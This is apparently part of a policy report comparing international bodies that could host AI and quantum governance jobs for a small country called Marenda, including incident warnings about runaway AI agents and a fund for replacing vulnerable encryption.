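| Job | What somebody has to do | What the host needs most |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific assessment | Review the evidence and publish findings | Experts whom governments can't overrule |
| Agreeing norms | Run talks on a common text | Members from every region |
| Setting standards | Turn norms into requirements that engineers can test | Technical staff, and companies in the room |
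| Checking compliance | Compare what states and companies do with what they promised | Access to evidence, and freedom to publish |
| Responding to incidents | Get warnings to the affected country quickly | Contacts that work, and the trust of developers |
| Sharing access and money | Collect funds or computing time and hand them out | Legal power to hold money, and auditors |

Some of these jobs conflict. An organisation that pays for training in a country may hesitate to publish that the country broke a rule, and scientists who also negotiate will come under pressure to soften their findings. Dividing the jobs among several hosts avoids these conflicts, but each host adds meetings that a small ministry has to attend.

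For AI, the UN's Scientific Panel already assesses the evidence, the Global Dialogue discusses norms, and ISO, IEC and ITU write standards. No international body has clear responsibility for the other three jobs. For quantum technologies, little exists beyond standards committees.

### Six criteria for a host

- **Membership.** Can every affected country join, and do the developers' home countries already belong?
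- **Legal mandate.** Do the organisation's treaty and its members' decisions cover the job? If not, who could extend them, and when?
- **Expertise.** Have its staff done similar work before?
- **Budget.** Who will pay when the first donor leaves?
- **Voting rule.** Can poorer countries pass a decision together, and can one country block it?
- **Acceptance.** Do the United States and China, home to nearly all frontier developers, take part?

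Those choosing a host would do better to pick the two criteria that the job can't do without, reject every body that fails either, and compare the rest on the other four. Adding up scores would be misleading, because wide membership can't make up for lacking the legal power to hold money.

### Seven possible hosts

| Body | Members | Relevant mandate and expertise | Money | How it decides | United States and China |
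|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN secretariat | 193 | Almost anything the General Assembly assigns | No new regular funds for the AI Dialogue | Assembly vote, usually after seeking consensus | China supports its AI work; the United States rejects it |
| ITU | 194 | Networks, technical standards, help for emergency teams | Contributions that each state chooses, and company fees | Usually consensus; one vote per state | Both active |
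| UNESCO | More than 190 | Ethics, education and science, including quantum | About 8% of it came from the United States | One vote per state | China belongs; the United States leaves at the end of 2026 |
| UNCTAD and its science commission | 195, with 43 on the commission | Trade, technology and development | Small | Usually consensus; the commission only advises | China belongs; the United States announced its withdrawal in January 2026 |
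| World Bank | 189 | Loans, grants and digital projects | Large | Votes weighted by shareholding | Both shareholders; the United States has about 16% of votes in the main lending arm |
| OECD | 38 | AI principles, policy data and incident monitoring | Members' dues and donations | Consensus | The United States belongs; China does not |
| WAICO | 38 signatories | Civilian AI, but no work so far | Undecided | Consensus, then a two-thirds vote | China leads; the United States has not signed |

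**The UN secretariat or ITU.** The General Assembly can give the secretariat a subject that ITU's telecommunications treaty would not cover, but ITU has better relations with Washington than the secretariat does. ITU's secretary-general, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, is American and won a second term at a conference in Doha with 164 of 173 votes (Pham, *ITU re-elects Doreen Bogdan-Martin for second term as secretary-general*). At the same conference, 179 member states agreed by consensus on ITU's priorities, including AI (Gibson, 2026, *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies*).

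That vote measured support for a candidate, and governments still disagree about how far ITU's powers should reach. CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* notes that the closing announcement left open questions about ITU's role in internet governance. ITU is therefore the better choice to host a technical service such as a warning system, while the secretariat is the better choice to host talks on a political text.

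UNESCO has more experience with both technologies than UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. It wrote the Recommendation on AI ethics and coordinated the international year of quantum science. UNCTAD knows more about how technology moves between countries, and it staffs the Commission on Science and Technology for Development. Despite the American withdrawals, UNESCO can still train physicists, although it will have less money to do so. Talks on quantum export licences would achieve little without the United States, which issues many of those licences, but the commission could still help developing countries prepare a joint position for talks held elsewhere.

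Neither the OECD nor WAICO includes both leading AI powers, and together they would still leave out more than 110 UN members. The OECD is much further ahead in practice because it has staff and already collects developers' reports under the G7's Hiroshima process. WAICO's agreement makes it an independent organisation, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), so its own Council would have to accept any work that UN members wanted to give it. Guterres told the conference that launched WAICO that "every nation needs a seat at the table", Xinhua reported, but about four-fifths of UN members had still not signed its agreement by November.

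### Nuclear, aviation and climate bodies as models

People who propose a new AI organisation usually compare it with an older one. The comparison helps only if the conditions that made the older organisation work also hold for AI or quantum technologies.

| Model | Feature worth copying | Condition behind it | AI | Quantum technologies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear (IAEA) | Inspectors check what states declare | Scarce material that inspectors can measure | Large data centres are visible, but anyone can copy a published model | Machines are few and bulky, but one machine can serve chemistry and code-breaking |
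| Aviation (ICAO) | Common standards and shared accident investigations | Aircraft have to land, and crashes leave wreckage | Services arrive over the internet, and the developer holds the logs | Customs can stop a machine, but not rented computing time |
| Climate (IPCC and the UN climate convention) | Scientists assess, and governments negotiate separately | Open research and a common unit, tonnes of greenhouse gas | Companies hold much of the evidence, and risk has no agreed unit | States may keep their best results secret |

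The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) combines inspections with technical help, and the World Internet Conference recommends the same combination for AI. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) discusses similar inspections of large data centres, but warns that agreement becomes harder to reach as monitoring becomes more intrusive. Such inspections might detect a large undeclared training run, but they would not stop a criminal from using an open-weight model they had already downloaded.

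The nuclear system is also unequal. Countries without nuclear weapons accept inspections in return for a promise of help with peaceful uses of nuclear energy, while the treaty doesn't require the five recognised nuclear powers to accept the same inspections. An AI version could easily put more duties on Marenda than on the countries that build the models.

A less famous nuclear agreement, the convention on early notification, fits Marenda's problem better. Governments adopted it five months after the Chernobyl accident of April 1986, and it came into force that October. It requires a state to immediately warn, directly or through the IAEA, any country that its radioactive release could affect. Such a release is hard to hide, and workers at a Swedish power station detected the Chernobyl fallout before the Soviet Union admitted the accident. An AI agent in a land registry leaves no similar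 trace abroad, so an AI rule would have to require developers to monitor their agents and keep records, as well as report what they find.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits how well governments supervise aviation. Ho and colleagues suggest that countries might refuse AI imports from places that an international body had not certified, much as they refuse flights from countries with inadequate oversight. Marenda could enforce such a ban in public contracts, but could hardly stop people from downloading a model at home.

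ICAO's accident rules would be easier to adapt to AI. The country where an aircraft crashes leads the investigation, and the countries that designed, built, registered and operated it may send representatives. If an AI agent broke into Marenda's land registry, Marenda would lead the inquiry and the developer's government could take part. Because a break-in leaves no wreckage for Marenda to examine, the rules would need an extra clause requiring the developer to preserve and share its logs.

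Ho and colleagues note that research on the risks of advanced AI was thin compared with climate science, where 234 scientists from 66 countries drew on 14,000 papers to write a recent IPCC assessment. An established host can also lose a major member. In January 2026 the United States announced that it would leave both the IPCC and the UN climate convention.

### The four models of 2023

Much of the later debate follows the paper by Ho and colleagues, which lists eight things that international institutions might do about advanced AI and groups them into four models. Four of the paper's 11 authors worked for Google DeepMind or OpenAI, so they knew the technology well, but such institutions might regulate their employers.

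| Model | Purpose | Precedent | Main obstacle in 2023 | Closest equivalent in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Build scientific agreement on benefits and risks | IPCC | Little research, and political pressure | The UN's Scientific Panel |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set safety standards, help states apply them and perhaps monitor compliance | ICAO, the IAEA and the Financial Action Task Force | Slow standard-setting, and states that won't join | None |
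| Frontier AI Collaborative | Buy or build advanced AI and share it | Gavi, which buys vaccines for poorer countries | Dangerous uses, and users without power, internet access or skills | None on that scale |
| AI Safety Project | Bring researchers, models and computing power together | CERN | Access to companies' models, and loss of staff from their safety teams | The network of safety institutes, in part |

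Ho and colleagues leave open whether new or existing bodies should host international frameworks. They also think small groups of frontier states may have to deal with urgent risks before others join.

Their example of a group whose rules spread is the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. They write that many non-member states adopt its standards because they see a benefit in doing so. States that fall short can also be put on the group's list of countries under increased monitoring, which can make foreign banks more cautious. Nigeria, which was not a member, spent more than two years on that list. A small AI club could spread its rules just as well and still leave LMICs complying with rules they had no part in writing.

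The Collaborative would offer poorer countries the most. Ho and colleagues suggest using access to its models as a reward for joining a safety agreement. But they doubt that access alone would do much for development, since a clinic, for example, would also need electricity, an internet connection and trained staff to use the models. The eight functions do not include incident response, which the events of autumn 2026 made much more urgent.

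### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

The World Internet Conference borrows from several existing bodies for its UN-centred system. It takes binding dispute settlement from the World Trade Organization (WTO) and the duty to report outbreaks from the World Health Organization (WHO). Both organizations have suffered from American opposition. The WTO has had no working appeals court since December 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of judges, and the United States left the WHO in January 2026.

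The Center on International Cooperation proposed that governments spend about two years negotiating a single "roadmap" with six annexes. The annexes cover tests of frontier models, trustworthy information, access to computing power, AI in public services, compatible regulation and the choice of institutions. Existing bodies would keep leading in their own fields. The last annex would compare three ways to coordinate them: an AI governance council, a mechanism linking UN agencies, and an observatory that gathers information.

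The observatory looks like the most useful start for a small country, because governments could set it up without first settling who holds power. A council would have more authority, but countries would first have to struggle over seats. The third option would mostly strengthen the joint working group on AI that UN agencies already have. The first Dialogue ended with four general points of agreement, far short of six negotiated annexes.

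*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes relying on private certifiers instead. A government would authorise several competing bodies to inspect AI developers. Developers could choose whether to join, and those that met the standard would be protected from certain lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Ball expects ordinary regulators to adapt too slowly.

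Competing certifiers might well learn faster than a UN committee, and a ministry in Marenda could ask bidders for certificates from them. The legal protection for certified developers is harder to accept. If a criminal used a certified model to rob a Marendan bank, an American court might have to reject the bank's claim against the developer because of an arrangement that Marenda never joined. An LMIC asked to recognise such certificates could insist on a compensation fund for foreign victims.

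### One framework for AI and quantum technologies, or two

A single framework for AI and quantum technologies would suit small ministries because the same few officials follow both subjects, and one set of meetings costs less than two. With both technologies, a foreign supplier or its government could also cut off a service without warning. In a combined negotiation, Marenda could make concessions on AI and ask for encryption help in return.

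The encryption discoveries of December 2026 add to this case because they came from AI companies. If the two frameworks were unconnected, each secretariat might assume the other would warn the affected countries.

One argument for governing AI and quantum technologies separately is that disputes over AI could delay money for encryption audits. Developers and their governments will fight over AI duties, while few governments object openly to replacing weak encryption. Replacing encryption is also a long engineering project with known standards, whereas AI rules have to cover models that change every few months. Quantum talks would need military and intelligence officials sooner than AI talks, so the civilian Global Dialogue could not host them.

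Two linked frameworks are a better choice than a single one. They could share a directory of emergency contacts, use the same clause requiring suppliers to give notice before withdrawing, and require any AI company that discovers a weakness in encryption to tell both secretariats. The programme suggested for Marenda leaves 65 of its two officials' 170 free days unused, so they could spend 20 of those on a second set of meetings. A country with one official might reasonably prefer a single framework.

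### Assigning frontier AI incident reporting

The 24-hour deadline that Marenda wants for warnings about runaway agents has a precedent. Under the International Health Regulations, a government has 24 hours to tell the World Health Organization about an event that it has judged a possible international emergency.

The host has to reach both the victims and the developers, so membership and acceptance are essential. The OECD and WAICO lack the necessary membership, and UNESCO and UNCTAD lack the necessary acceptance once the United States leaves. The World Bank meets both requirements but has little experience passing on urgent technical warnings.

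The UN secretariat has run a directory of government contacts for serious cyber incidents since 2024, and more than 100 states have joined it. ITU has helped many countries set up emergency teams and already works with companies. Since Washington opposes the secretariat's role in AI, ITU is the safer host, with the OECD supplying a common format for reports. The service could work like this:

1. The developer writes directly to the affected country's emergency team within 24 hours and copies in ITU.
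2. The team confirms receipt. If it doesn't, ITU staff try a second contact on the next working day.
3. Within 30 days, the developer explains the cause, which data the agent reached and what it has changed.
4. ITU publishes yearly totals for each company without naming the victims.

Direct warnings keep the service cheap because its desk needs staff only during office hours. Two people at an assumed $150,000 each would cost $300,000 a year. Staffing the desk around the clock would take just over five people, because a year has 8,760 hours and one person works about 1,700 of them, and would cost nearly $800,000. Six developers could cover the $300,000 with fixed fees of $50,000 each. These fees would give them less influence than voluntary gifts, which they could withdraw.

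The duty should fall on companies rather than on specific models. Ball points out that developers update their models almost weekly and that size thresholds soon become obsolete, so a list of covered models would always be out of date.

ITU could not inspect a developer that stayed silent, but countries could send ITU their own incident registers, and it could publish how many incidents victims had found before the developer reported them. This would embarrass a careless company but carry no fine. The service would also miss most attacks that use open-weight models, because the developer usually can't see who is using them.

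Governments have only just settled ITU's priorities, and the next conference to set them is due in 2030. Rather than wait, Marenda and its allies should ask ITU's Council, which meets every year, to approve a voluntary trial.

### Assigning a fund for changing encryption

A body that hosts a fund must have a legal mandate to hold and pay out money and a budget that can support the staff. The World Bank clearly meets both criteria best. The UN secretariat can also run trust funds, but the UN's proposed AI fund has made no known payments so far. ITU and UNESCO know the subject better and could advise on it.

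The World Bank's weakness is its voting rule, which favours rich shareholders, but a fund it hosts can have its own board. The board of the Pandemic Fund, which the Bank has hosted since 2022, has nine seats for contributing governments and nine for governments that receive grants. The executive committee of the ozone treaty's Multilateral Fund is also evenly split, with seven members from developed countries and seven from developing countries. That fund pays developing countries the agreed extra cost of replacing equipment that uses banned chemicals. Replacing vulnerable encryption is a similar expense, because a country has to change working equipment to meet a danger it did not create.

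The fund should begin with audits, because estimates for the whole migration vary too widely for donors to plan around. If 40 countries each needed an audit at Marenda's estimated price of $285,000, the audits would cost $11.4 million, or about $12.5 million with 10% for administration. The whole migration in the same countries would cost between $600 million and $26 billion, based on Marenda's two rough estimates of $15 million and $650 million per country.

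Using an existing fund would be faster than creating a new one. In 2021 the World Bank set up a cybersecurity trust fund with money from Estonia, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands, and those donors could agree to add encryption audits. Recipients would have less say than on a board with equal representation, which is acceptable for a first round of audits but not for deciding who receives hundreds of millions of dollars. Each recipient country should choose its own auditor, because some donors' intelligence agencies would like to read its traffic.

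### American opposition

On 19 November 2026, President Trump told leaders of Asia-Pacific economies in Shenzhen that the United States would not allow regulation to "stifle" AI. News reports differ on what kind of regulation he opposed. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026), a Bloomberg story, has him opposing "any form of robust regulation", which would include strong domestic rules. Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) has "globalist regulation", which would cover only international rules. A treaty with inspectors would be unacceptable to Trump under either version.

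President Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). His statement makes China easier to invite, but it doesn't commit the country to letting outsiders examine Chinese models.

The United States does use rules to control AI beyond its borders. Days before the speech, its Commerce Department issued a rule that would require data-centre operators in Singapore and four LMICs (Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia and Thailand) to get American licences for some dealings in advanced chips. Business Standard reports that the aim is to stop China and other adversaries from using American-designed chips offshore. Washington's objection seems to be to others writing rules for American companies.

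This favours modest proposals. Trump also said AI's "bad elements" need careful management, and a contact list with voluntary warnings takes no power away from the US government. American companies could join a trial even if their government stayed out. If neither took part, the service would miss most frontier developers, and it would be better to delay it than to claim it worked.

### Rival agencies and slow agreement

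UN agencies compete for a shrinking pool of donations. Oweke, the former G77 negotiator, writes for the Council on Foreign Relations that the agencies fight over mandates, lobby governments for a stronger role and interpret procedural rules to suit themselves. A small mission that relies on one agency for advice may end up defending that agency's budget. It should put procedural questions to a second agency or to the G77's experts.

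The Center on International Cooperation proposes that the UN secretary-general map the existing bodies and set out the options. That would help, but the secretary-general also runs one of the bodies competing for the work, the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. Governments could ask outside reviewers to check the results. They could also name one lead agency for each task and fund it only for that task, which would give agencies less to compete for.

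Slow agreement is harder to fix. Chesterman argues that major changes in international institutions need a crisis, and gives the two world wars and the atomic bombings as examples. His example of swift action is the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. He adds that AI is moving fast without the kind of scientific consensus that exists on climate change.

Careful drafting can still save time. Governments could agree on a short duty to warn and put the contact list and reporting form in an annex that experts update. Parties to the Montreal Protocol can tighten existing limits by a two-thirds vote, without new ratification, if majorities of both developed and developing countries agree. The same voting rule in an AI framework would protect LMICs. If change does follow a crisis, countries with a finished text will be much better placed than those that start drafting afterwards.

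### Private control of the technology

States can agree on a framework that fails to bind the companies that make the decisions. Chesterman cites the Global Digital Compact, in which governments commit to making their digital laws comply with international law but merely "call on" companies to respect its principles. A host body that admits only governments could repeat this mistake.

ITU's mix of members is a reasonable compromise because only states can vote in its governing bodies. For the warning service, developers would help design the report form, and governments would decide what it must contain.

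Contracts could make the duty binding sooner. Marenda and its four allies could require every company that supplies AI to their governments to join ITU's service and preserve its logs, or else pay a refund or a fine. A contract doesn't need the approval of the company's home government, but it would bind only companies that want to sell to those five countries, and a large developer might choose not to sell there. Developers would find it much harder to refuse a clause shared by all 55 members of the African Union.
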